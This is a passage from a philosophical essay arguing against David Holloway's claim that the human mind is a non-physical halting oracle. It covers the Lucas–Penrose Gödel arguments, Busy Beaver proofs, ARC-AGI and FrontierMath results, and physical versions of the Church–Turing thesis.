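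Some models can also explain the structure of a sentence. In a February 2025 version of *Large Linguistic Models* (2023), Gašper Beguš and colleagues gave four models linguistics problems in which they had to separate the readings of ambiguous sentences, identify nested structures, draw tree diagrams and work out the rules behind sets of sounds. "I saw the man with the telescope", for example, needs two diagrams because either person might have the telescope. OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, produced correct analyses and did far better than GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Beguš and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning made the difference, but they describe their tests as preliminary case studies.

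Elliot Murphy and colleagues reached less favourable conclusions, also in 2025. They reported that a version of OpenAI's later o3 model failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure. It had trouble with comparisons such as "More people have been to Paris than I have", which sounds acceptable but has no clear meaning. It also confused requests for ungrammatical sentences with requests for meaningless ones. OpenAI has since replaced both o1 and o3, so neither result shows what the best current systems can do.

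Researchers had already disagreed about how to test such models. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical, repeating each question several times. The models were often wrong, changed their answers and tended to say yes. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that direct questions underestimate what a model has learned. They compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct and incorrect versions of a sentence, and found that the results matched human judgements well. Dentella's group objected to tests that people cannot take. *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (Dąbkowski and Beguš, 2023) reports a related complaint from the linguist Roni Katzir that language models do not distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical. A common mistake may be more probable than a correct but unusual sentence.

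Nested clauses caused a similar dispute. Dąbkowski and Beguš mention an earlier study in which language models performed below chance on some long-distance dependencies. The study concluded that people process grammar much more robustly. Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that the people in these comparisons had received instructions and practice, while the models had not. When he gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people, even on more deeply nested sentences.

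In a 2025 study, Dentella and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 80 people on four kinds of construction, including nested clauses. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time and the people 76%. But GPT-4 did better only on the grammatical sentences, and it was slightly more likely to change its answer when asked again. An ordinary computer program therefore came close to human performance at recognition, with a different pattern of mistakes. Those mistakes may well show that GPT-4 processes language differently from people, but they don't show that the task is beyond Turing machines, since the people were also wrong about a quarter of the time.

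## Whether human reasoning exceeds every algorithm

Language does not support step 5 of Holloway's argument, that human beings are at least oracle machines. Another possible source of support is mathematics. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued from a theorem of Gödel's that no machine can do all the mathematics a mind can. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and Holloway presented it sympathetically in *Why the Human Mind Cannot Be Reduced to A Mathematical System*, published in Mind Matters. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that computationalism is false if the argument works. Most logicians think it fails, though they disagree about where.

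### Lucas's argument

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are exact enough for a machine to check every proof. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove G. One can reason about G as follows:

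1. Suppose that F proves G.
2. Checking a proof comes down to arithmetic, so F also proves "F proves G".
3. F can prove that G is equivalent to "F does not prove G". Since F proves G, it proves "F does not prove G" as well.
4. F has now proved a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.
5. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to the mind. His argument comes down to six steps:

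1. A machine follows a finite number of definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is the work of such a machine, and that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its sentence G.
4. I can see that G is true.
5. So I can do something that F cannot, and I am not F.
6. The same reasoning works for every other machine, so I am not a machine.

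An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the new machine would have a different Gödel sentence that it could not prove. The engineer could also add an operation that produces an endless series of Gödel sentences, but a finite rule would still generate the whole series, so the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares this to the fact that there is a larger number than any given number, but no number larger than all of them. In the same way, he says, we may be able to build a machine that imitates any particular piece of thinking, but no machine can imitate every piece.

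Turing's theorem about machines is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to computers directly. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explained that he preferred Gödel's because it also raises questions about truth. Penrose's 1994 version, which *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) summarises, is closer to Turing's. Let A be a procedure that combines every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never halts. A takes two numbers, q and n, and halts only if computation number q never halts on input n. If we always give A the same number twice, it becomes a computation with one input, so it is computation number k for some k. Running A on k and k is then the same as running computation k on input k. If this computation halted, A would have shown that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So it never halts, and A cannot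 show this, although we have just done so.

### The missing premise

Penrose's reasoning works only if A is sound, meaning it never gives a wrong verdict. Lucas's step 4 has the same weakness. The five-step proof shows that G is true *if F is consistent*, so to know that G is true, a person must also know that F is consistent.

F is no worse off than the person up to this point. The proof is elementary enough for F to carry it out, so F proves

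Con(F) → G,

where Con(F) is a sentence of arithmetic that expresses F's consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows at once. If F is consistent, it cannot prove Con(F), because it would then be able to prove G. Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. For Lucas to be ahead of the machine, he must know that Con(F) is true, and Gödel's theorem does not provide that knowledge.

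The missing premise can be false even when a system looks sound. Gottlob Frege built a formal system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Anyone who applied step 4 to Frege's system before Russell's discovery would have mistakenly "seen" that its Gödel sentence was true.

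Lucas accepted that nobody has an absolute proof of consistency. He replied that a mind can step outside a system and argue informally for its consistency, and that we must assume our own consistency for thought to be possible. But we can need an assumption without knowing that it is true. A machine could also assume that its reasoning is consistent, or cite its long record without contradictions as evidence. It would have a problem only if it added Con(F) to F as an axiom and still claimed that the enlarged system was the whole of its reasoning, and a person who did this would have the same problem.

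The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a related point with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but that does not show that their mental powers differ in kind from his.

Adding one consistency statement after another does not remove the difficulty. In 1939 Turing studied such series and continued them past infinitely many additions. He found that for any program that never halts, some system in an extended series proves that it never halts. But someone has to choose the right description of the series, and that description can already encode whether the program halts. No Turing machine can pick out all the correct descriptions, and Lucas gives no reason to think that people can.

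### Machines that make mistakes

Turing considered the argument from Gödel's theorem before Lucas did. In a 1947 lecture he said that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent, and that the theorems have no bearing on machines that sometimes make mistakes. In 1950 he added that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas answered the second point well. A computationalist has to say that some particular machine matches a given mind, so Lucas needed only to find a fault in each machine proposed, without claiming that people are superior to machines in general.

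Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves everything, so such a machine could produce any sentence. Lucas objected that people do not assert everything. When they find a contradiction in their beliefs, they give something up, so their inconsistencies are like occasional malfunctions rather than part of the design. He also rejected a machine that suppresses each contradiction by discarding the longer proof, because it would accept a rule of inference on one occasion and refuse it on another for no good reason. He concluded that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself.

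*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (Savelyev, 2022) analyzes that case. It describes a machine that prints arithmetic statements, with a plus sign when it accepts one and a minus sign when it withdraws one. A statement is *stable* if the machine accepts it at some point and never withdraws it afterwards.

The stable statements of an ordinary program can form a set that no Turing machine can list. For example, a program could work through all programs p₁, p₂, p₃, … in stages. At each stage it accepts one more statement of the form "this program never halts" and runs each program it has reached a little further. If one of them halts, it withdraws the statement about that program. It eventually corrects every mistake, so its stable statements are exactly the true ones. The program is therefore eventually right about every halting question, although it is a Turing machine and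 has no oracle. However, it has no way to tell which of its current statements are final.

People also make mistakes, correct them and seem to get closer to the truth in the long run. The program shows that correction alone can explain this improvement, so the improvement does not show that people have Holloway's oracle. To show that, people would need to know when they have reached the final answer in cases where no program could know this.

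Savelyev proved that Gödel's results extend to machines of this kind. Let F be the set of stable statements, and suppose that it includes the usual axioms of arithmetic. F is *1-consistent* if it is consistent and never proves that some number has an easily checked property while disproving it for each number in turn. There is a sentence α that F cannot prove if F is 1-consistent, so Lucas was right that correcting mistakes does not let a machine escape Gödel's results. But Savelyev also showed that ordinary arithmetic proves the conditional "if F is 1-consistent, then α". The machine can therefore again prove everything except the premise, that F is 1-consistent, which the person again has to supply.

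### Not knowing which machine one is

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that Lucas's argument supports a weaker conclusion than Lucas drew. Suppose I am a consistent machine. To produce my own Gödel sentence, I would need to have a complete description of my program and know that it was mine. Gödel's theorem may show that I could never know all this and also prove the program consistent, but it would not follow that I have no program.

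A short dialogue in *Non-computability of human intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) illustrates the point. An experimenter gives a mathematician a description of a machine, T, and tells him that T computes everything he will say. The mathematician replies that he knows he is sound, so T must be sound, and he can therefore construct T's Gödel sentence and see that it is true. The experimenter asks whether he actually asserts that sentence. He has to say no, because he can know that T is sound only if he knows that T really describes him, and he has only the experimenter's word for that. If he asserts the sentence anyway, he is making a claim without adequate grounds, which casts doubt on his belief in his own soundness.

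According to Holloway, Penrose thinks this is the only common objection with much weight. Penrose answers that mathematicians find proofs in different and often mysterious ways, but once one of them explains a proof, the others can all see that it is correct. If this ability comes from an algorithm, all mathematicians must share that algorithm, so it cannot be hopelessly obscure. They could then understand its Gödel sentence, and the contradiction would return.

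But people can share an ability without knowing how it works. English speakers mostly agree on which sentences are grammatical, but linguists still haven't written a complete grammar of English. Everyone with normal sight recognises faces, but nobody can state the rules they use. Agreement among mathematicians may show that their brains work in similar ways, or that they had similar training. It doesn't enable them to describe the algorithm they use, let alone prove that it is consistent.

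### Penrose's second argument

Penrose had a further argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, which he stated more clearly in his 1996 reply to his critics. It is meant to work even if I don't know which machine I am:

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that I am F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On the same supposition, the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
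4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to include everything I can derive from that supposition.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The argument no longer depends on an experimenter's word, since "I am F" is now only a supposition. It depends entirely on step 2. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers showed that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. Consider a sentence S that is true exactly when I do not accept S as certain. If I accepted S, I would know that I accepted it, so I would also accept that S is false, and my beliefs would contradict each other. If I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I can therefore conclude that I do not accept S. But then S is true, and I have just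 proved it, so I do accept it, which contradicts my conclusion.

If Chalmers is right, no mind can be certain of its own consistency in the way Penrose requires, whether it is a machine, an oracle or an immaterial soul. Another assumption might be false instead, such as the assumption that I always know what I accept. Either way, the contradiction arises without assuming that I am a computer, so Penrose can't attribute it to computationalism.

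The logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem, but he objected mainly to the picture of mathematics behind the argument. Mathematicians use trial and error, insight and guesswork before they write a proof, rather than searching mechanically through the consequences of fixed axioms. Feferman therefore thought it misleading to treat an actual mathematician as a formal system. His objection also counts against Lucas's first step, because a computer can guess, test and revise its conclusions too. Although its program is exact, the mathematical statements it accepts need not be the theorems of a formal system that it relies on.

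In a 2018 paper, Savelyev tried to repair Penrose's second argument. He dropped Gödel's theorem, worked directly with Turing machines and required only that one limited part of a person's output be sound. He concluded that at least one human being could not be both computable and sound in this sense, but he later withdrew the paper. In 2022 he gave a reason to think that any such attempt must contain an error. Penrose's method turns the description of a machine into a sentence, and a program could carry out every step. It is hard to see how following those steps could prove that the person following them is not a machine. Savelyev credits the philosopher Peter Koellner with finding the specific faults in Penrose's reasoning.

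### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion. In a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in 1951, he argued that at least one of these statements is true:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses any finite machine.
- There are Diophantine problems that the human mind can never solve.

A Diophantine problem is the problem of determining whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, as x² = 2y² + 1 does when x is 3 and y is 2. Gödel reasoned that if all the mathematics people can ever establish were the output of a consistent machine, the machine's Gödel sentence would be true, but people could never prove it. One can restate that sentence as the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solution.

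Gödel believed the first statement and hoped to rule out the second. He found it hard to accept that people would ask questions that human reason could never answer. His view expressed confidence in reason, but the theorem leaves both possibilities open, and both statements could even be true. A computationalist can accept the second.

The meaning of "the human mind" is also unclear. Actual people will prove only finitely many theorems, and some machine could list them all. Gödel had in mind an ideal mathematician with unlimited time who never makes a lasting mistake. Savelyev objects that this idealisation may itself introduce the ability beyond any algorithm that the argument is supposed to reveal. His self-correcting machines are ordinary programs, yet the complete set of their stable statements may be beyond any Turing machine.

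He therefore restated the disjunction in terms of the statements of arithmetic that a majority would accept and never give up if human mathematics continued for ever. If this set includes the usual axioms, at least one of the following is true: no self-correcting Turing machine could produce the set, the set is not 1-consistent, or some true statement of arithmetic cannot be proved from it. Savelyev finds the second possibility almost inconceivable, because human knowledge appears to converge on the truth, but he does not choose between the other two. Holloway needs the first to be true, and neither Gödel's work nor Savelyev's establishes it.

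### How long a small program can run

The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives evidence about how well people can determine whether a program will halt. Some Turing machines with n states and only the symbols 0 and 1 eventually halt when started on a tape of 0s, while others run for ever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

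For two states, the answer is six. One of the winners runs like this:

| Step | State | Reads | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | prints 1, moves right, goes to B |
| 2 | B | 0 | prints 1, moves left, goes to A |
| 3 | A | 1 | leaves the 1, moves left, goes to B |
| 4 | B | 0 | prints 1, moves left, goes to A |
| 5 | A | 0 | prints 1, moves right, goes to B |
| 6 | B | 1 | leaves the 1, moves right, halts |

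Anyone who knows S(n) can solve the halting problem for all machines of size n that start on a blank tape, by running each one for S(n) steps. So no program computes S(n) for every n, although people may be able to find particular values.

By 1983 mathematicians had proved that S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but they could not prove that no other halting five-state machine runs longer. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove it.

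An online group called bbchallenge determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but most differ only in the names of their states or in rules that they never use. Leaving these out reduces the list to 181,385,789. The group wrote programs called deciders, each of which can settle whether machines of a certain kind halt. One decider runs a machine for up to 130 steps and looks for a halt or a repeating pattern, which settled about 97% of the list. Most of the other deciders look for a description that fits the starting tape, still fits after every step, and never fits a tape on which the machine would halt. If such a description exists, the machine runs for ever.

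The deciders left 13 machines, each of which needed its own proof. One behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before settling into a repeating pattern. An anonymous contributor known as mxdys combined the deciders and the individual proofs in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, and bbchallenge announced the result in *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. The proof shows that about 48 million of the machines halt and 133 million do not.

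This proof was an impressive feat of human reasoning, but it did not go beyond what an algorithm can do. Coq accepts only proofs that follow its rules, so a Turing machine that generated every possible Coq proof in order of length would eventually print this one, though it would take impractically long.

### Where people get stuck

The six-state case is much harder. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes too many steps to write as an ordinary power. If N is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below, then the machine takes more steps than the value of a tower of N twos.

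The machines that may never halt are a greater obstacle. One of them, nicknamed Antihydra, carries out a simple calculation. It starts with 8 and repeatedly applies this rule:

- If x is even, replace it with 3x/2.
- If x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2.

The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if, at any point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Of these first eight numbers, six are even and two are odd. If odd and even numbers keep appearing about equally often, the machine will never halt. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that it ever will at below one in 10 to the power of 224 million.

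Nobody can prove that it won't. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem that asks whether every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians have very few methods for problems of this type. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided six-state machines at the end of October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. Estimates give at least one machine about a 2 in 5 chance of halting, so neither outcome is a clear favourite. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they place this prediction in a long tradition of hopeful ones.

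Larger machines can encode the consistency question on which Lucas's argument depends. One with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but ZF cannot prove this. Most mathematicians would say that it never halts, because the axioms seem true of sets and a century of use has produced no contradiction. These are good reasons but not a proof, and a program could take the same evidence into account.

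A complete halting oracle could immediately determine whether Antihydra or the ZF machine halts, and with one the group would not have needed two years of work on deciders. Holloway claims only that people have a partial oracle, which makes predictions harder to derive. Even so, if people had a useful partial oracle, they should sometimes reach verdicts on difficult machines without a proof or a statistical estimate, and those verdicts should be right more often than those of any program of similar size and training.

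The bbchallenge project has come close to running this experiment by accident. Hundreds of people have taken part in its discussions. They settled machines when somebody found a new decider or proof, and they remain stuck on machines that lead to known hard mathematical problems. Their confidence about Antihydra comes from a probability calculation, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad calculation of this kind can make it seem certain that a machine halts when it provably does not. None of this excludes a weak oracle that works only where people also have proofs, but the proofs already explain everything such an oracle would explain.

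### The ARC puzzles

In 2024, Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* returned to the objection that someone might always discover a better algorithm tomorrow. Holloway answered it with a different test, modeled on one from physics. John Bell proved a limit on what can happen if particles affect each other only locally. Experiments exceeded the limit, so physicists had to give up the assumption. Holloway suggests that if people exceed a limit on algorithms, such as the halting problem, the theory of true artificial intelligence is likewise false.

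Holloway's evidence was ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles for testing how efficiently a system learns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Holloway reported that people could solve about 85% of the puzzles and the best algorithm 30%. He argued that one can model the solver as a halting oracle because each puzzle requires a new principle. He concluded that people's consistent success "strongly suggests the human mind is non-algorithmic", and added that it remained to be seen how well the results would hold up.

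Holloway deserves credit for naming a test that could count against his claim. But his comparison with Bell fails because nobody has proved a limit on the percentage of ARC puzzles an algorithm can solve. In a common version of Bell's experiment, every local theory gives a certain quantity a value of at most 2, and physicists have measured about 2.8. The 30% figure for ARC was only the best result so far, and a new program could exceed it.

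The puzzles also do not require an oracle. A program could try short rules one after another, run each on the example grids for at most a million steps, and keep those that give the right results. With this limit, it does not have to determine whether a rule would run forever. It might miss a rule that is slow to apply, but people solve the puzzles in minutes and are unlikely to be using such rules. For any fixed set of puzzles, there is also a program that stores the answers, so some Turing machine can get a high score.

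Machines have since exceeded the human score Holloway gave. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. By then the foundation had released harder versions. The third, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), as revised in April, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

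In September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing which information is available to the model. The lower score is the fairer comparison with earlier models. The higher score shows how much the surrounding software matters, but that software is also a program, so the combination is still an algorithm. The foundation does not claim that the model has general intelligence.

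Consistent success at ARC doesn't show that a solver has a halting oracle, because these computers also succeed consistently, and by definition no computer program can be a halting oracle. Some of the models' insight may come from the people who designed them and wrote their training data, as Holloway could object. But human solvers also rely on what others have taught them, and the puzzles were supposed to test both on equal terms.

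### Mathematics by machine

Holloway claimed in 2019 that no program can discover mathematical truths beyond the limits of its code. If he meant that programs could not produce mathematics that is new and difficult by human standards, the evidence from 2026 is against him, though some of it is much firmer than the rest.

The firmest evidence concerns problems whose answers others can check. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems whose top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best model solved about 5% of these when the tier appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no machine had solved. Epoch declared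 the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. These results show great skill, but not discovery in the full sense, because the people who set the problems already had the answers.

Artificial intelligence has also begun to help with open problems. Volunteers have used it far more in the six-state Busy Beaver project than they did for five states. Blanchard and colleagues say that they did not use AI code completion in the five-state proof. For six states, bbchallenge reports that AI has automatically settled whether some of the remaining machines halt and has translated arguments into a form that a proof checker can verify. A checked proof is equally good whether a person or an AI produced it.

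OpenAI has made much larger claims. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a checker similar to Coq. Anyone with the files can run the checker, though a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI accepts that the manuscripts without formal proofs could contain errors. Until specialists have examined them, they are a company's claims about its own product. Outsiders also cannot test the model to learn how it reached its results or how much help it had.

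Holloway could accept all the checked results and reply that each follows from axioms people chose. No machine has yet proposed a new axiom that mathematicians have accepted, and the ability to find new axioms is what impressed Gödel. But most human mathematicians never do this either, and Holloway's argument is about human beings in general. He would also have to rule out that people find new axioms by guessing, testing the consequences and drawing on experience, all of which a self-correcting program can do.

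When a program succeeds at a task, it proves that the task does not require an oracle, so human success at the same task is not evidence that people have one. The program's success does not prove that people do the task by computation. For example, a pocket calculator shows that addition is computable, but not how a child adds. People might have an ability beyond every Turing machine and use it to do things that machines can also do, or use it only in ways that nobody has yet thought of testing. The ARC scores and the new proofs therefore do not rule out Holloway's step 5, but they remove the evidence he offered for it.

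## Whether what no Turing machine can do must be non-physical

Even if better evidence showed that people can do something no Turing machine can, Holloway would still have to show that the ability is not physical. He argues this in a few sentences of his Mind Matters essay. He writes that the oracle in an oracle machine "cannot be a machine" and that Turing machines can copy all physical machines (step 6), so the oracle "lies beyond physical mechanism".

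### Turing's remark about oracles

The claim that an oracle cannot be a machine goes back to Turing. In the 1939 paper that introduced oracles, he imagined some "unspecified means" of answering questions that no Turing machine can decide. He declined to discuss the oracle's nature "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine".

The philosopher Jack Copeland takes "machine" here to mean "Turing machine". On this reading, Turing's remark follows from the definition, because an oracle answers a question that no Turing machine decides. The oracle might still be a device of some other kind. In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland notes that Turing called the whole apparatus "a new kind of machine". Copeland treats the oracle as a black box, like the parts of an ordinary Turing machine that read and write symbols, whose workings Turing did not describe either. Copeland's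 quotation from the passage stops just before the words "cannot be a machine", which are the best evidence against his reading.

Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges thinks Turing meant what he wrote. Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, argues that the oracle stands for steps that are not mechanical at all, and compares them with intuition. Turing's 1936 paper had already described "choice machines", which are also only partly mechanical because they stop and wait for a human operator to make a decision. When Turing surveyed the kinds of machine in 1948, he left oracles out. Church, who supervised Turing's doctorate, also seems to have used "machine" broadly. In 1937 he described a computable sequence as one that a machine "occupying a finite space and with working parts of finite size" could write down.

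Hodges's reading is probably the better one, but it doesn't help Holloway much more than Copeland's does. The operator of a choice machine isn't a mechanical part of it, but that doesn't make the operator non-physical. Turing was using oracles to explore pure mathematics, and his remark wasn't a claim about what the universe contains. Hodges also agrees with Copeland that nobody should assume without investigation that the physical world is computable.

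Copeland proposes two hypotheses on which step 5 holds and step 7 fails. The brain might be an oracle machine, or it might be something that an oracle machine could simulate but a Turing machine could not. In either case the mind could be entirely physical. He thinks the first hypothesis would even vindicate functionalism, because the description of an oracle machine doesn't specify what it is made of.

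If the argument from Gödel's theorem worked, it would rule out Copeland's first hypothesis. But Copeland points out that Penrose's version works equally well against machines with a halting oracle, against machines with an oracle for the halting problem of those machines, and so on without end. Penrose accepted this and called it "rather alarming". The argument therefore also counts against Holloway's model of the mind as a halting oracle.

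### Versions of the physical thesis

Without Turing's remark, Holloway has only step 6, the physical Church–Turing thesis. People often think that Turing proved this thesis or something like it. Copeland calls this mistake the "Church–Turing fallacy" and finds it in philosophers who reject dualism. Searle, for example, inferred from Church's thesis that a computer could simulate a brain. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that Turing's results entail that a computer can produce any systematic pattern of responses. But the correct answers to the halting problem form a systematic pattern, and Turing proved that no Turing machine can produce it. His theorems are about the limits of Turing machines, and only evidence about nature can show whether physical things have the same limits.

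Turing's former student Robin Gandy published a careful version of the thesis in 1980. He considered machines that work in separate steps without randomness. He assumed that their parts cannot be smaller than some fixed size and that signals between the parts have a maximum speed. From these assumptions, and some principles about how the parts fit together, he proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever such a machine computes. The proof covers machines with any number of parts that all change at once, which Turing's analysis of a person with pencil and paper does not. But Gandy left out analogue machines, in which quantities vary continuously, and the nervous system may be partly analogue.

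In 1985 David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, and Stephen Wolfram separately proposed versions of the Church-Turing thesis that cover physical systems in general. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini later called such versions "bold" and those that cover only computing systems "modest". Copeland and Shagrir add a "super-bold" version in *Physical Computability Theses*.

| Version | What it claims |
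|---|---|
| Gandy's | A Turing machine can compute whatever a discrete machine without randomness computes. |
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes. |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including its whole future. |

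The difference between the bold and super-bold versions is like the difference between running a program and knowing whether it will halt. A Turing machine might be able to calculate where the planets will be on any date, even if no Turing machine could determine whether the solar system will stay stable forever.

Holloway's phrase "all physical machines" suggests the modest version, but his conclusion depends on the bold one. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends only the modest version, which covers only computing systems. If that version is right but the bold one is not, a brain might do something uncomputable in a way that doesn't count as computing. It would still be as physical as a planet, which Piccinini does not think computes anything as it orbits the sun.

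Piccinini objects to bold versions because most physical quantities, if they vary continuously, have values that no Turing machine can compute. If two rods had such lengths, nobody could give a Turing machine the exact values, so it could not add them exactly. Copeland and Shagrir's wording avoids the problem by requiring accuracy only to some chosen degree. A machine given each length to ten decimal places can compute the combined length to nine.

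The best evidence for the bold thesis is that the known laws of physics mostly define functions that are computable in this approximate sense. Fox adds that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though much more slowly. This is a good reason to expect brains to be computable, but that expectation is an inference from the laws found so far. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether the modest, bold or super-bold version is true.

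### Possible exceptions

One proposed physical oracle stores its answers in a single quantity. Copeland and Diane Proudfoot suggested in 1999 that the electric charge on a capacitor might equal an uncomputable number, such as the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who could measure the charge with unlimited precision could then read off which programs halt. Hodges discusses this in *My Publications* under the heading "April Fool?" Charge comes in whole electrons, and a millionth of a coulomb is about 6 trillion of them. A capacitor with this charge could store at most about 42 binary digits, the answers for 42 programs. Someone would also need to know those answers already to charge it correctly.

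In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an exception in the wave equation, which describes sound and light. They proved that even if a Turing machine can calculate a wave's initial shape to any accuracy, there may be no way to calculate its height at a certain place and time later on.

A wave's height and its slope behave differently in this respect. In three dimensions, the height that a wave will have at the centre of a sphere depends on both its height and its slope at the sphere's surface some time earlier. One can construct a suitable wave as follows:

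- Add up many ripples, one for each program that eventually halts.
- Give the ripple for program number p a slope of 2⁻ᵖ at the surface of the sphere.
- If the program halts after s steps, make its ripple no higher than 2⁻ᵖ/s.

The wave's height is computable. Running the first thousand programs for a thousand steps each gives it to within a thousandth, because the remaining ripples add less than a thousandth altogether. But the total slope at the surface is the sum of 2⁻ᵖ over all programs that halt. Computing its binary digits would solve the halting problem, so the slope is uncomputable. The wave's height when it reaches the centre depends on this slope.

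The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied that such a complicated starting shape was unlikely to arise naturally, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places. The shape would need extremely small ripples. The ripple for the five-state Busy Beaver machine could be at most a 47-millionth as high as if the machine had halted after one step. The ripple for the best six-state machine would be smaller than an atom in any wave that could fit inside the observable universe. In 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that a Turing machine can calculate the later wave if it has approximations to both the initial height and the initial slope. Pour-El and Richards's theorem shows that a law of physics can turn computable conditions into uncomputable results, but nobody could use it to build an oracle.

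Another approach is to fit an endless computation into a finite time. Copeland, in *Even Turing Machines Can Compute Uncomputable Functions*, describes a machine that performs each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes a second, the machine finishes all its steps within two seconds, even if there are infinitely many. If it also has a hooter that sounds when the program halts, two seconds of silence would prove that the program never does. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because the theorem is about Turing machines, and adding a hooter and a stopwatch makes this a different kind of machine. Bertrand Russell thought it "medically impossible", but not logically impossible, for a person to run through all the digits of π in this way. For a machine with a tape, speeding up like this would be physically impossible, because even with squares only a millimetre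 apart, the machine would have to move faster than light by its fortieth step.

General relativity may offer a way around this limit, because clocks can run at different rates. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground. In a *Malament–Hogarth spacetime*, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, the difference can grow without limit, so that a computer's entire endless future lies in a traveller's past. The mathematician István Németi and his colleagues worked out how one might use this to solve the halting problem:

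1. The traveller writes down 0, for "never halts", and leaves a computer on Earth running the program.
2. She flies into a huge, slowly rotating black hole along a carefully chosen path.
3. If the program halts, the computer sends her a signal, and she changes the 0 to a 1.
4. After perhaps an hour by her own clock, any signal that the computer will ever send has reached her, so the number she has written is correct.

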